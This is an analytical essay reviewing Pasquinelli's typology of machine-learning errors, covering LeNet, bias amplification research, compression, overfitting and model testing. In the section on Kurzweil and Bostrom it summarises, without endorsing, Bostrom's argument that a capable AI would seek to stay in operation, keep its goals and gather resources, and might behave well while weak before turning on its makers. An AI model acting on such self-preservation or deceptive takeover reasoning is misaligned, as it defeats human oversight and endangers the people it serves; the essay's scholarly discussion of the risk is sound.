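# Matteo Pasquinelli's "How a Machine Learns and Fails": a typology of machine-learning errors

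## The 2019 essay and its account of how machines learn

*How a Machine Learns and Fails* (2019) is an essay by the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli on the errors of machine learning. Machine learning means building a program by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit example data, and most of what is now called artificial intelligence (AI) relies on it. The essay, subtitled "A Grammar of Error for Artificial Intelligence", appeared in issue 5 of the journal *spheres*. Its grammar lists the mistakes these programs make, the stage at which each one enters, and the harm it can do. Pasquinelli argues that the errors are "native" to the statistical method, so sloppy engineering cannot explain them all.

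Pasquinelli was then professor of media philosophy at the University of Arts and Design in Karlsruhe. His research group there describes the essay, which students discussed in a course, as a condensed introduction to machine learning and its limits. That helps explain its unusual mix of textbook chapter and polemic.

Pasquinelli and Joler (2020), in *The Nooscope manifested*, reworked the 2019 essay around a large diagram and added a much longer argument about the human labour behind AI. Four editors of the Argentine journal *Hipertextos* translated the original into Spanish, with the author's permission, as *Cómo una máquina aprende y falla* (2022). The abstract of an Italian version, *Una macchina che apprende sbagliando* (2025), repeats the 2019 conclusion almost word for word, so Pasquinelli evidently still stands by the inventory.

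### Reading handwritten digits

The essay's main worked example is LeNet, a family of networks that Yann LeCun began developing in 1988 to read handwritten numbers. It is a good choice because the builders of an early version published a frank account of its mistakes.

The task is to turn an input *x*, the image of a digit, into an output *y*, its label, without anyone writing rules for what makes a 7. The builders collect images whose labels they already know, choose a function *f* with many adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights), and run a procedure that changes those numbers until *y* = *f*(*x*) roughly holds for the examples. Then they apply *f* to new images. This is called supervised learning because every example comes with its answer. The task is classification when *y* is a category, such as a digit or "cat", and regression when *y* is a continuous number, such as a credit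 score estimated from a student's age.

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues used images of 16 by 16 pixels, so *x* was a list of 256 numbers. The network had ten outputs, one per digit, and the wanted values were +1 for the correct digit and −1 for the other nine. If the image shows a 7 and the network returns 0.6 for "7", 0.2 for "1" and −1 for the other eight digits, the nonzero squared gaps are (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The average over all ten outputs is 0.16. This average is the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the wanted values.

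Training reduces the loss. For each weight *w*, an algorithm works out how the loss *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, and then moves *w* a small step η in the direction that lowers it:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Back-propagation computes all these slopes efficiently, starting from the outputs and working back through the layers of the network. Le Cun and colleagues used a more elaborate variant and went through their examples 30 times, which took about three days. Pasquinelli quotes the critic Dan McQuillan, who calls machine learning "simply mathematical minimisation", which is accurate as a description of the training step.

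Pasquinelli divides the apparatus into data, algorithm and model. The data come first, and their preparation has four stages: production, capture, formatting and labelling. In the digit case, people wrote zip codes on envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Postal Service contractors digitised the envelopes, located the codes and cut them into single digits. The researchers then shrank every digit to fit the same grid, and each digit carried a label. Pasquinelli thinks this work probably matters more than the technical settings of the algorithm.

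The digit readers support this. On 2,707 test digits not used in training, the network got 3.4% wrong, or about 92 digits, all of them handwritten. About half of these errors came from faulty cutting, where a stroke of one digit was lost or left attached to its neighbour. Another quarter came from wrong labels. Some of the remaining images were ambiguous even to people, and only "in a few cases" did the network fail for no discernible reason. Roughly three quarters of the errors therefore came from how the data was prepared, before the statistical model was applied. This is good evidence for Pasquinelli's emphasis on data, but a problem for the stronger thesis that error belongs to the statistical model.

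The algorithm is the adjusting procedure just described. Pasquinelli writes that there is "no scientific method to evaluate" its product, since training stops when a human operator finds the error rate acceptable. This conflates measuring the error rate with deciding what rate is acceptable. Statisticians can estimate the rate on fresh examples, with a margin of uncertainty, but they can't determine from statistics how many misdirected letters a post office should tolerate.

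The model is the function that training produces, and it is far smaller than the data. Le Cun and colleagues trained on 9,840 images, or about 2.5 million pixel values, and ended with 2,578 independent parameters, roughly one for every thousand pixel values. Pasquinelli and Joler make the same comparison for a later image network, which takes up 92 megabytes, against about 150 gigabytes of training pictures. The 2019 essay and the text with Joler both treat this compression chiefly as loss. But Le Cun and colleagues kept the number of free parameters low on purpose, because a network with too many would have failed on new digits. Much of what their network discarded, such as the slant of a stroke or a slight shift to the left, should be ignored when reading digits, so a size ratio alone doesn't show whether the lost information mattered.

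Pasquinelli also names three modalities, or ways of operating. Training abstracts a pattern from the examples. Classification recognises the pattern in a new case. Prediction, in the essay's vocabulary, generates new patterns, as when a network trained on a composer's music produces a melody in that style. This label can mislead, since engineers also call a classifier's output a prediction. Pasquinelli adds that generation runs the model "backwards", from label to image. Some image experiments work like that, but a language model produces text by running forwards, one likely word after another.

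The passage on LeNet contains a factual error because it confuses an early version of the network with later ones. Pasquinelli says that the training data came from MNIST, a database of handwritten digits, and cites *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). That paper used digits from the US Postal Service, and MNIST did not yet exist. Yadav and Bottou, who reconstructed the database's history in *Cold Case* (2019), report that it was ready by the summer of 1994. Later versions of LeNet did use it.

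The slip doesn't affect the explanation of learning, but it weakens an aside. Pasquinelli remarks that the digits came from "two social groups only", high school students and employees of the US Census Bureau. This is true of MNIST but not of the 1989 network, whose digits came from people whose mail passed through Buffalo. Those digits were also harder to recognise. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a fair number of them look unrecognisable even to people, which is rare in MNIST.

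The real history of MNIST would have supported Pasquinelli's argument better. MNIST derives from a government collection in which employees wrote the training digits and students wrote the test digits. The students' digits were substantially harder to read, so the choice of whose handwriting went into each set affected how good a network seemed to be. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups so that the training and test sets would match.

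### The nooscope

Pasquinelli calls this apparatus the nooscope, from the Greek for knowledge and for looking. He draws on Leibniz, who in 1677 promised a numerical language that would strengthen the mind far more than lenses strengthen the eye. In the essay's optical metaphor, the training data project a beam of light, the algorithm and its model diffract it, and it returns to the world distorted. Pasquinelli uses this metaphor polemically, in place of the comparison with a brain, to present machine learning as an instrument people use, like a telescope, rather than as their rival.

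A lens and a model both bring out structure that people would miss unaided, and both distort in ways that follow from how they were made. This distortion is regular, so people can study it and partly correct for it. The best thing about the analogy is that it allows an instrument to be both useful and skewed.

The lens analogy does not hold for the source of the distortion. An optician grinds a lens to a formula that does not depend on the stars, but a model gets its shape from the data it is supposed to show. The data are therefore both the light and the grinding tool. Pasquinelli and Joler have trouble with this themselves, since they introduce the model as the final picture and, almost immediately afterwards, as the lens.

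Image generation further strains the comparison with an optical instrument. A bad lens distorts what is in front of it, but a generative network can add things that aren't there. Pasquinelli and Joler report that networks translating medical images put tumours into scans where there were none, because the training images were unbalanced. They quote the media scholar Fabian Offert, who says that viewers of such pictures think they are looking through the network when they are looking *into* it. Unlike a telescope, the digit reader also makes decisions, and a wrong one can send a letter to the wrong town.

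### The argument in steps

Pasquinelli doesn't number the steps of the argument, and some of them sit in asides. Put in order, they run like this:

1. A model is a statistical approximation. It roughly describes how outputs went with inputs in past data, and it always has a margin of error.
2. The data are a partial sample of the world. They carry existing inequality, and the people who capture, format and label them add distortions of their own.
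3. A model is much smaller than its data, so building it compresses information and loses some.
4. This loss is uneven. It amplifies the bias already present and wipes out fine social and cultural distinctions.
5. A model records correlations. People who read them as causes commit a fallacy, which becomes political when institutions act on it.
6. A model reproduces the regularities of the past, so it can neither recognise nor invent something truly new.
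7. When institutions use models to measure and govern people, the main effect is therefore normalisation, a pull of people, categories and works towards an average or a norm.

Few statisticians would dispute that models are approximations or that data are partial, but neither claim establishes normalisation. An approximation can be wrong in all directions equally, and a small model can drop noise while keeping every distinction that matters. The argument for normalisation depends on the claims that models lose information unevenly and are blind to novelty. These claims are empirical and may be true of some systems and false of others. The fallacy about causes is slightly different, since Pasquinelli blames it on people and not on the machine.

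### Does AI lack a methodology of error?

Pasquinelli opens the essay by arguing that the field of AI has nothing comparable to the Enlightenment's treatment of error. The historian David Bates argued in *Enlightenment Aberrations* (2002) that the Enlightenment was new in how it treated error. Its thinkers, in his account, gave error a part in the search for knowledge and arrived at "a modern idea of truth defined by error". AI developers, Pasquinelli says, have many tricks for correcting errors, but they rarely discuss the nature of error or what their approximations do to society.

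The first half of this claim is hard to sustain. Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, traces how error came to drive learning. Nineteenth-century astronomers treated error as the gap between known measurements and an unknown true value, which they approached by averaging many measurements. In the mid-twentieth century John von Neumann, working on networks of unreliable parts, called error "an essential part of the process under consideration". Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early learning machine called the perceptron, then redefined error as the difference between the response obtained and the response desired, and sketched a way to send corrections back through a network. By 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had made back-propagation work on a wide range of tasks. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik later classified learning tasks by their loss functions. Regression, for example,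 uses squared loss, while pattern recognition uses a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one.

Machine learning defines its tasks by how it counts mistakes, so its practitioners have thought about error, and they also check one another's work. In 2019, the year of Pasquinelli's essay, Yadav and Bottou asked whether 25 years of reuse had spoiled the MNIST test set. They reconstructed 50,000 long-lost test digits and found that a LeNet-type network misread 1.08% of them, compared with 0.82% of the official ones. The published scores had somewhat overstated accuracy, but the ranking of methods stayed broadly the same.

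But Campolo's history also supports a complaint that Pasquinelli could fairly make. Error in this sense is always distance from a *desired* output, and the loss does not show when the desired output is itself wrong. About a quarter of the network's test errors on the Buffalo digits came from wrong labels, so the score penalized answers that may well have been correct. Researchers noticed this only by looking at the images. A second look usually settles whether a digit is a "7" or a "1", but it may not settle whether someone is "creditworthy", because people disagree about what the right answer would be.

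Pablo Velasco, a scholar of digital design at Aarhus University, made a related point in a 2019 comment on the essay in *spheres*. Velasco doubts that developers are simply unaware of error, and argues that the word has changed its meaning in their practice. Error is now whatever misses the target within a model, one more quantity to optimise, and describing development as steady improvement hides failure. This diagnosis is better than Pasquinelli's and closely fits Campolo's account.

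Some engineers, however, did consider what a mistake would mean to users, and designed for it. Le Cun and colleagues observed that a user cares less about the raw error rate than about how many doubtful cases the machine must reject to reach a given accuracy. With 9% of the handwritten digits rejected, the error on the rest fell to 1%. Abraham Wald, whom Campolo credits with an early statistical use of the word "loss" in 1939, had already proposed stating the importance of an industrial error in money. The tools for weighing consequences are therefore old, but Pasquinelli's complaint about social impact still applies to whether a company uses them and whose losses it counts.

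Velasco's other objection concerns explanation. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, followed rules that a person can understand. With AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, anyone with access could read every parameter and still not learn why it chose a move. Engineers therefore often build a second system to interpret the first, as Nvidia did when it mapped which parts of a camera image mattered to its driving network. An explanation of an error then describes a proxy model rather than the original. Velasco overstates this by concluding that all interpretation relies on proxies, just after distinguishing explanations after the fact from attempts to interpret a model directly. A proxy can also be tested by changing the input it identifies as decisive and checking whether the original network's output changes, though Velasco's worry is sound where nobody runs the test.

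### Kurzweil and Bostrom

Pasquinelli rejects two opposing camps, which he calls "integrated" and "apocalyptic", labels borrowed from Umberto Eco. The integrated camp follows the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who, according to Pasquinelli, expects mathematics to solve every problem and mass automation to leave the social order undisturbed. Pasquinelli cites no text by Kurzweil for this, and the description reads more like a caricature than a summary.

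Pasquinelli says that apocalyptic thinkers such as Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), warn of machines out of control because they misunderstand the "black box" effect, the difficulty of tracing how a large network reaches its output. He thinks their position borders on conspiracy theory because it treats AI as something that people cannot study, know or control.

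Bostrom's argument has two main parts. The first is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not share people's goals. The second is that most goals give a capable agent reason to stay in operation, keep its goals unchanged and gather resources. Neither part depends on the machine's reasoning being opaque. If engineers could read every line of that reasoning, and the machine had reasoned that people stood in the way of its goal, the conflict would remain. Opacity matters for detection. Bostrom describes a machine that behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong, and that danger grows if nobody can read its plans. Better interpretation would help guard against the danger, but it would not refute it.

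Pasquinelli is also less confident about black boxes than the accusation requires. He credits researchers with breaking into them, but concedes in a footnote that full interpretability "remains a myth, too". The essay's more serious reply to Bostrom is the claim that a statistical model can only rearrange its past. If that holds without exception, this technique will never produce a machine that can outmanoeuvre its makers by means they had never thought of.

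## Bias in the world, in the data and in the algorithm

Pasquinelli starts the inventory of errors with bias because its social effects are plain and people already argue about it. *How a Machine Learns and Fails* divides bias into three kinds, according to whether it enters in the world, the data or the algorithm.

World bias is inequality that exists in society before anyone collects data. If most of a country's surgeons are men, an accurate set of photographs of them will show mostly men. Pasquinelli worries that once a program encodes such an inequality, people will mistake it for a neutral fact.

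Data bias enters when people capture, format and label the data. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures used to train many image networks, has far too many dog breeds and bird species. Pasquinelli and Joler recount that when a programmer ran one of these networks in reverse to bring out its stored patterns, feathers and dog eyes appeared everywhere.

Algorithmic bias, in the essay's sense, occurs when the learning algorithm further amplifies the bias in the world and in the data. For example, a program learns from cooking pictures in which a third of the cooks are men, then labels only a sixth of the cooks in new pictures as men. The essay also calls this "statistical bias", which is unfortunate because statisticians use that term for a systematic error in an estimate, whether or not it affects any social group.

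Pasquinelli borrows a further distinction from a 2017 lecture by the AI scholar Kate Crawford. An algorithm does allocation harm when it withholds a resource, for instance by denying mortgages to a minority. It does representation harm when it denigrates a group, under-represents it or describes it wrongly. Google Photos, for example, once labelled Black people as gorillas. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Price of Fair PCA* that such results are repugnant even if nobody loses access to anything. Crawford's distinction sorts the consequences of bias rather than kinds of bias, as the essay uses it, because any of the three biases can lead to either harm.

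The essay is strongest on labels. Pasquinelli says dataset builders often take their categories from old, conservative taxonomies, which then gain a new, computational authority. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database of English words, and anonymous workers sorted the pictures for a few cents per task. Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen found that about a hundred pictures of people carried the label "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person". As with "creditworthy", more careful sorting would not have helped, because a photograph cannot show whether someone is a failure. But people chose the category and can delete it.

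### Do algorithms make inequality worse?

The essay's strongest claim is that algorithms make inequalities "even more unequal" because they compress information. Pasquinelli compares this to anamorphic painting, which keeps the shape of a thing but stretches its proportions. This claim can be tested, since proportions can be measured.

Suppose that 70% of cooking pictures show women, and that a program has no other clue about who is in a picture. If it always outputs the likelier label, it will label every picture as showing a woman. If it picks labels at random in proportion to the data, it will label about 70% of them that way. In both cases the model stores the same single number, 0.7, which is correct. The amplification comes from the rule that turns this number into a label, not from compression.

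The first rule is right 70% of the time, while random picking is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A developer who only counts wrong answers will therefore choose the first rule, even though it never labels anyone a man. Real programs have visual clues, so they should rely on the majority label mainly in doubtful cases, and the effect should be smaller.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found roughly this in *Men Also Like Shopping*, the study that started this line of research. They used about 60,000 pictures labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures used for training, but in only 16% of the program's answers on new pictures. Across 212 activities the skew grew by 5 percentage points on average, and by about 7 for activities that already leaned heavily towards one sex. But it grew in only 46% of the activities,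 so amplification was a tendency with many exceptions. In a second task, recognising objects, the skew grew by 3.6 points on average.

Zhao and colleagues then changed how the trained model chose its answers, without retraining it. They adjusted the scores so that the gender ratio for each activity, over the whole test set, stayed close to the ratio in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, while accuracy on the activities fell only slightly, from 24.14% to 24.01%. Much of the amplification therefore came from the last step, as in the toy example. Some remained, probably because it was tied to the images themselves.

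### Image generators

These were old classifiers. Picture generators raise the new difficulty of choosing what to compare their output with. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written prompts. They asked it for people in 62 occupations, using prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in the output with the share in training pictures whose captions named the same occupation, and measured how much further from 50% the output was. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. The average across occupations was 12.57 points.

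The captions complicate this apparently strong support for Pasquinelli. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The one-word prompt "mechanic" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and women make up a smaller share of the mechanics in those pictures. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% were women, the same share that the program produced. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with better-matched texts.

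| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All training captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Prompts copied word for word from the captions | 0.68 |

The last row makes the program look slightly better than it is, because many of the copied captions state the person's gender and the program only had to follow them. Without those captions the figure is 2.05. One of the four prompts, which asked for "a portrait photo", also still showed 8.72 points of amplification under both restrictions. Some amplification therefore remains, but most of the original effect was, in the essay's terms, data bias that looked like algorithmic bias. This distinction doesn't help someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but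 it suggests that the developers should work on the captions first.

The settings used to generate an image can also affect bias. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. The user can set the number of steps and how closely the picture must follow the prompt. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied these settings while keeping the trained models fixed. One model had been trained on handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where each digit had a usual background colour that appeared in 90% of its examples. The usual colour appeared less often than in the training data when the model used few steps, and more often when it used many. Making the model follow the digit label more strictly also increased the bias.

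When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a lawyer, the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3% as the number of steps increased, and men made up the rest. The score for picture quality levelled off early, while the skew kept growing. Roos and colleagues did not establish the share of women among lawyers in the training data, so this case shows only that the settings affect the skew. They also suggest that a very large number of steps comes closest to what the model has learned. If so, the amplification in the digit model was present all along, and the short runs hid it.

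The best evidence for Pasquinelli comes from Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*. They trained diffusion models on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 41.68% of the people are men, and generated 10,000 pictures. The models differed in depth, meaning the number of stages that turn a picture into an increasingly abstract description. Men made up 40.33% of the generated people with two stages, 37.22% with four and 28.85% with six. Hakemi and colleagues' explanation is that abstract descriptions merge neighbouring examples, and a merged group comes out looking like its majority. Their explanation is very close to the essay's idea that abstraction wipes out distinctions.

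But they also built a two-stage model with about as many parameters as the six-stage one, and it produced 40.85% men. Both models were trained on the same pictures, so the ratio of data to model size was about the same, yet the six-stage model distorted the proportions badly while the two-stage model barely did. The algorithm can therefore amplify bias, but this depends on its design, and compression in Pasquinelli's sense doesn't predict it.

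Researchers don't agree on how to measure bias amplification. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) examines programs that write captions for pictures. If a program wrongly writes that a woman is holding a knife, it may have inferred the woman from the knife or the knife from the woman, and correcting each mistake requires different training pictures. When four measures were applied to one program's treatment of race, two came out positive and two slightly negative. Nair and colleagues recommend their own measure. Anyone who says that a program amplifies bias should at least say which measure they used.

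### The homemaker analogy

Pasquinelli's closing example comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which studied word embeddings. These represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. The program word2vec produced these lists from a large body of Google News text. A computer can use them to solve analogies by arithmetic. For example, it can subtract "man" from "king", add "woman", and look for the nearest word, which should be "queen". Given "man is to computer programmer as woman is to *x*", the computer returned "homemaker". Pasquinelli takes this to show AI "reinforcing stereotypes".

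However, the usual software can't return any of the words in the question, so the original test could not have produced the unbiased answer, whatever the embedding contained. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed this restriction and ran the query again, the answer was "computer programmer". The answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to *x*" changed from "gynecologist" to "doctor".

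Without the restriction, the method tends to repeat a word from the question, so it also answers that man is to king as woman is to king. Its accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74% to 21%. "Homemaker" and "computer programmer" are therefore both weak evidence of whether the embedding is biased. Nissim and colleagues say that embeddings do contain human biases, which other tests detect better. They object to analogies because the experimenter has so much freedom in choosing both the question and the answer. They found one group that had accidentally run its queries backwards and still picked out answers that fitted the stereotype.

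Another problem for the essay is that the analogy doesn't compare the embedding with the news articles it came from, which would be necessary to show that the program made a stereotype stronger. At most, the analogy shows that a stereotype in the text survived the processing.

### Compression and lost categories

Pasquinelli blames algorithmic bias on information compression, the loss of detail when a large dataset becomes a small model. The most direct test is to compress a network further and see which groups it becomes less accurate for.

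Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks on CelebA to recognise blond hair and pruned them, removing most of their weights during training. With 95% of the weights removed, overall accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which men were wrongly labelled blond rose by 49.54%, compared with 6.32% for women. Hooker and colleagues connect this with the rarity of blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training pictures, compared with 14% for blond women.

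These increases are relative, so they depend on the starting rates. The men's rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, and the women's from 4.12% to about 4.4%. The rate of the opposite error, missing blond hair that was there, rose more for women (40.30%) than for men (8.41%), although the full network already missed 62.65% of blond men. Total errors grew by almost the same proportion for both sexes. The contrast by age is clearer, with errors rising by 49.12% for older men and 7.96% for young men. Pruning hurt some groups much more than others, but the difference was not simply that men fared worse than women.

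Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain why small groups are vulnerable. Training ends roughly where the slope of the average loss is zero. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B 10%, and write *g* for the slope of each group's own average loss. Then

0.9 *g*<sub>A</sub> + 0.1 *g*<sub>B</sub> = 0, so *g*<sub>B</sub> = −9 *g*<sub>A</sub>.

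The minority's loss is nine times as steep and slopes the other way, so when pruning shifts the weights, a small shift that slightly lowers the majority's loss can raise the minority's by nine times as much. Tran and colleagues saw this pattern in a network that classified faces by ethnicity. Accuracy for the largest group, with 42% of the pictures, held steady or even rose, while accuracy for the smallest, with 7%, dropped sharply. They largely corrected the imbalance by adding a penalty for it during training. So compression can indeed widen the gap between groups, at least when engineers watch only the average.

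Pasquinelli goes further with the idea of category reduction, the loss of social and cultural distinctions through compression. The essay attributes this loss to dimensionality reduction, which describes each example with fewer numbers and discards whatever varies little. A yes/no trait held by a share *p* of people has variance *p*(1 − *p*). If 10 people in a group of 1,000 use a wheelchair, that trait has variance 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A trait that splits the group evenly has variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about 25 times as much. A method that keeps only high-variance traits will drop the wheelchair trait. Assuming that nobody uses a wheelchair is then correct for 990 people but wrong for all 10 wheelchair users.

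This is a real danger, and it shows how an average can hide a total loss. But it doesn't show that machine learning "necessitates" a reduction of labels and categories, as the essay claims. Dimensionality reduction changes the inputs, *x*, and leaves the set of labels, *y*, as it was. The digit reader still has ten possible answers however much its builders compress the pixels. A program may stop *using* a label because the features that pointed to it have gone, but anyone can find that error by checking each label separately. Engineers can also rescale the traits to equal variance first, so that a column is no longer dropped just because its trait is rare. By 2020, Pasquinelli and Joler were making the weaker claim that dimensionality reduction "can" lead to category reduction, citing Samadi and colleagues.

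Samadi and colleagues made a narrower finding about principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that looks for the combinations of features along which the data vary most and keeps only those. They compressed photographs of faces, rebuilt them, and measured the distance from the originals. No category vanished, but the rebuilt images were less accurate for women than for men, even when the sample contained equal numbers of both. Their remedy looks for a compression that adds the same amount of error for both groups, compared with the best that each could have had alone, and it needs at most one extra dimension. Two compressions of almost the same size can therefore treat people quite differently.

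The ratio of 150 gigabytes of pictures to a 92-megabyte network is weak evidence of how much the model distorts, although Pasquinelli and Joler say it partly describes this. Storing the same photographs at twice the width and height would make the ratio roughly four times larger without changing the people pictured or the resulting network. A network's file size can also shrink with little loss of accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues stored a network's weights in 8 bits instead of the usual 32, the weights took up a quarter of the space and accuracy went from 94.73% to 94.65%. The usual label changed for about 400 pictures. With pruned networks, they found that rare attributes were heavily over-represented among the pictures whose labels changed, which they could not have learned from file size alone.

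## Overfitting, approximation and correlation: is error built in?

Pasquinelli also uses compression to explain two standard errors, overfitting and underfitting. A model overfits when it follows chance details in its training data so closely that it handles new cases badly. It underfits when it misses real patterns. According to *How a Machine Learns and Fails*, an overfitting model has compressed nothing, while an underfitting one has lost most of the valuable information.

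Suppose a school records the heights of children aged 5 to 10, and the average rises steadily from 110 to 140 cm. A model that predicts 125 cm for every child underfits. A curve that passes through every recorded height overfits, because it treats one child's unusual height as typical of that age. A straight line fits well, and predicts 125 cm for a child of seven and a half. This is interpolation, or predicting within the range of the data. Pasquinelli rightly calls extrapolation, or predicting beyond that range, risky. The same line predicts a height of 320 cm for a 40-year-old.

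In a footnote, Pasquinelli calls underfitting "a sort of machine apophenia", after the human tendency to see meaningful patterns in random data. The comparison fits overfitting, in which a model treats noise as a pattern, rather than underfitting, in which it misses real patterns. Pasquinelli implies this himself in the main text, where he describes an overfitting model as having learned "everything including the noise".

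The mix-up matters for a later example. Pasquinelli writes that one can always find a correlation between someone's cheese consumption, ethnicity and credit score. This is nearly true within a single dataset. If an analyst tests 1,000 irrelevant traits against credit scores, using the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will seem related by chance. Only two or three of those 50 should pass again on fresh data. Testing on fresh data therefore exposes apophenia, but it doesn't fix underfitting, because a model that is too simple is wrong about both old and new cases.

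### Noise, bias and variance

Statisticians split a model's expected squared error into three parts. Let *y* = *f*(*x*) + ε, where *f*(*x*) is the true average outcome for input *x*, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Write *f̂* for the model that a random training set produces. Averaged over possible training sets and new outcomes,

E[(*y* − *f̂*(*x*))²] = σ² + (E[*f̂*(*x*)] − *f*(*x*))² + Var(*f̂*(*x*)).

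The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Suppose eight-year-olds average 128 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so the noise is 25. If models built from many different samples predict 126 cm on average, the squared bias is 4. If those predictions have a standard deviation of 3 cm, the variance is 9, and the total is 38. Underfitting mainly appears as bias and overfitting mainly as variance.

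In this formula, "bias" means statistical bias, not social bias. If a company has underpaid women for years, a model that predicts its salaries correctly on average has no statistical bias, but it reproduces the underpayment. A model that guesses everyone's height 2 cm too low is statistically biased but treats no group worse than another. Engineers who reduce statistical bias by fitting past data more accurately may therefore leave social bias intact.

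The formula also clarifies Pasquinelli's statement that "there is always a margin of error in machine learning". Variance comes from having finite data, and it shrinks as the data grow. Squared bias comes from a model too rigid to approximate *f*, and a more flexible model can reduce it. Only the noise remains however much data or flexibility is added. It comes from the world and from what people chose to measure, rather than from machine learning, so a human expert with the same information would face it too. Measuring more, for instance the heights of the children's parents, can lower it, and some tasks, such as addition, have no noise.

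### Perfect fit without failure

Pasquinelli says that a model that learns its training data "too well" will recognise only exact matches. Older textbooks similarly taught that as a model grows more complex, its error on new cases first falls and then rises.

Large networks often don't behave like this. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes a network with about 1.6 million parameters, trained on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. It classified every training picture correctly and still got about 86% of new pictures right, or 89% with two standard precautions against overfitting. When trained on random labels, such a network could still fit the training data, but it did no better than guessing on new pictures. So a perfect fit to the training data doesn't show how well a network will classify new pictures.

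Part of the confusion comes from the word "overfitting". As *Deep learning* (2021) points out, people use it both for fitting the data more closely than one should expect to and for predicting badly as a result. But a model can fit the data this closely and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. In practice, overfitting often falls between benign and harmful, though much closer to benign, according to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023). Nobody yet has a general account of when it becomes harmful.

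Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows the same behaviour in a much simpler model, a polynomial with powers up to 150. The training procedure penalises high powers more than low ones, so the curve stays simple when the data are simple, but it can still bend enough to fit pure noise. Wilson also sets out a guarantee that depends on how far one can compress the finished model. If *C* is its compressed size in bits and *n* the number of independent training examples, then with 95% confidence, and leaving out a small correction,

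true error ≤ training error + √((*C* ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*n*).

With a million examples, a model that compresses to 8,000 bits can do at most about 5 percentage points worse on new cases than in training. The formula gives no guarantee for a model that needs 8 million bits. This poses a problem for Pasquinelli's essay, which treats compression chiefly as loss, because a shorter description here is evidence that the model has found a real regularity.

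### The universal approximation theorem

Pasquinelli connects the success of neural networks with the universal approximation theorem, which he takes to mean that they can "guess any function" given enough layers and computing time. George Cybenko proved an early version in 1989. He showed that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function to within any tolerance above zero, across the whole of a closed, bounded range of inputs. Such a network may need an enormous number of units, but not many layers. The theorem doesn't involve computing time, because it concerns what networks can represent.

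The theorem shows that limited expressive power is not a permanent source of error. It doesn't establish whether training will find a suitable network or how many examples that would take. It also guarantees nothing outside the chosen range, so a network that matches children's heights perfectly could still predict any height for the 40-year-old. Polynomials, too, can approximate any continuous function within a chosen range, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, so the theorem can't explain why neural networks do better than polynomials.

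### Testing a model

Against the essay's "no scientific method", Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of uncertainty of a test. If a model's builders try it on *n* fresh cases, then

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives *t* = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). For 10,000 cases this is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model gets 5% of the test cases wrong, its true error rate lies between 3.6% and 6.4%, with 95% confidence. The calculation works for any model, including one that nobody can interpret, but it can't prove that a model is perfect. A model that makes no mistakes in 10,000 cases could still, by a similar calculation, have a true error rate of 0.03%.

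The guarantee depends on two conditions that often fail in practice. First, the test cases must play no part in building or choosing the model. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the textbook, writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Benchmarks, or shared tests, "followed no scientific principles", which is close to what Pasquinelli says, yet they worked better than theory predicted. When researchers retrained the main image networks on a deliberately different dataset, the models ranked in the same order. But their accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, so a score of 95% describes a model's performance on one particular dataset.

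The second condition is that future cases come from the same population as the test cases. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the assumptions that fail when developers build and test a model on one population and people use it on another. Adding more test cases from the original population doesn't correct for the difference.

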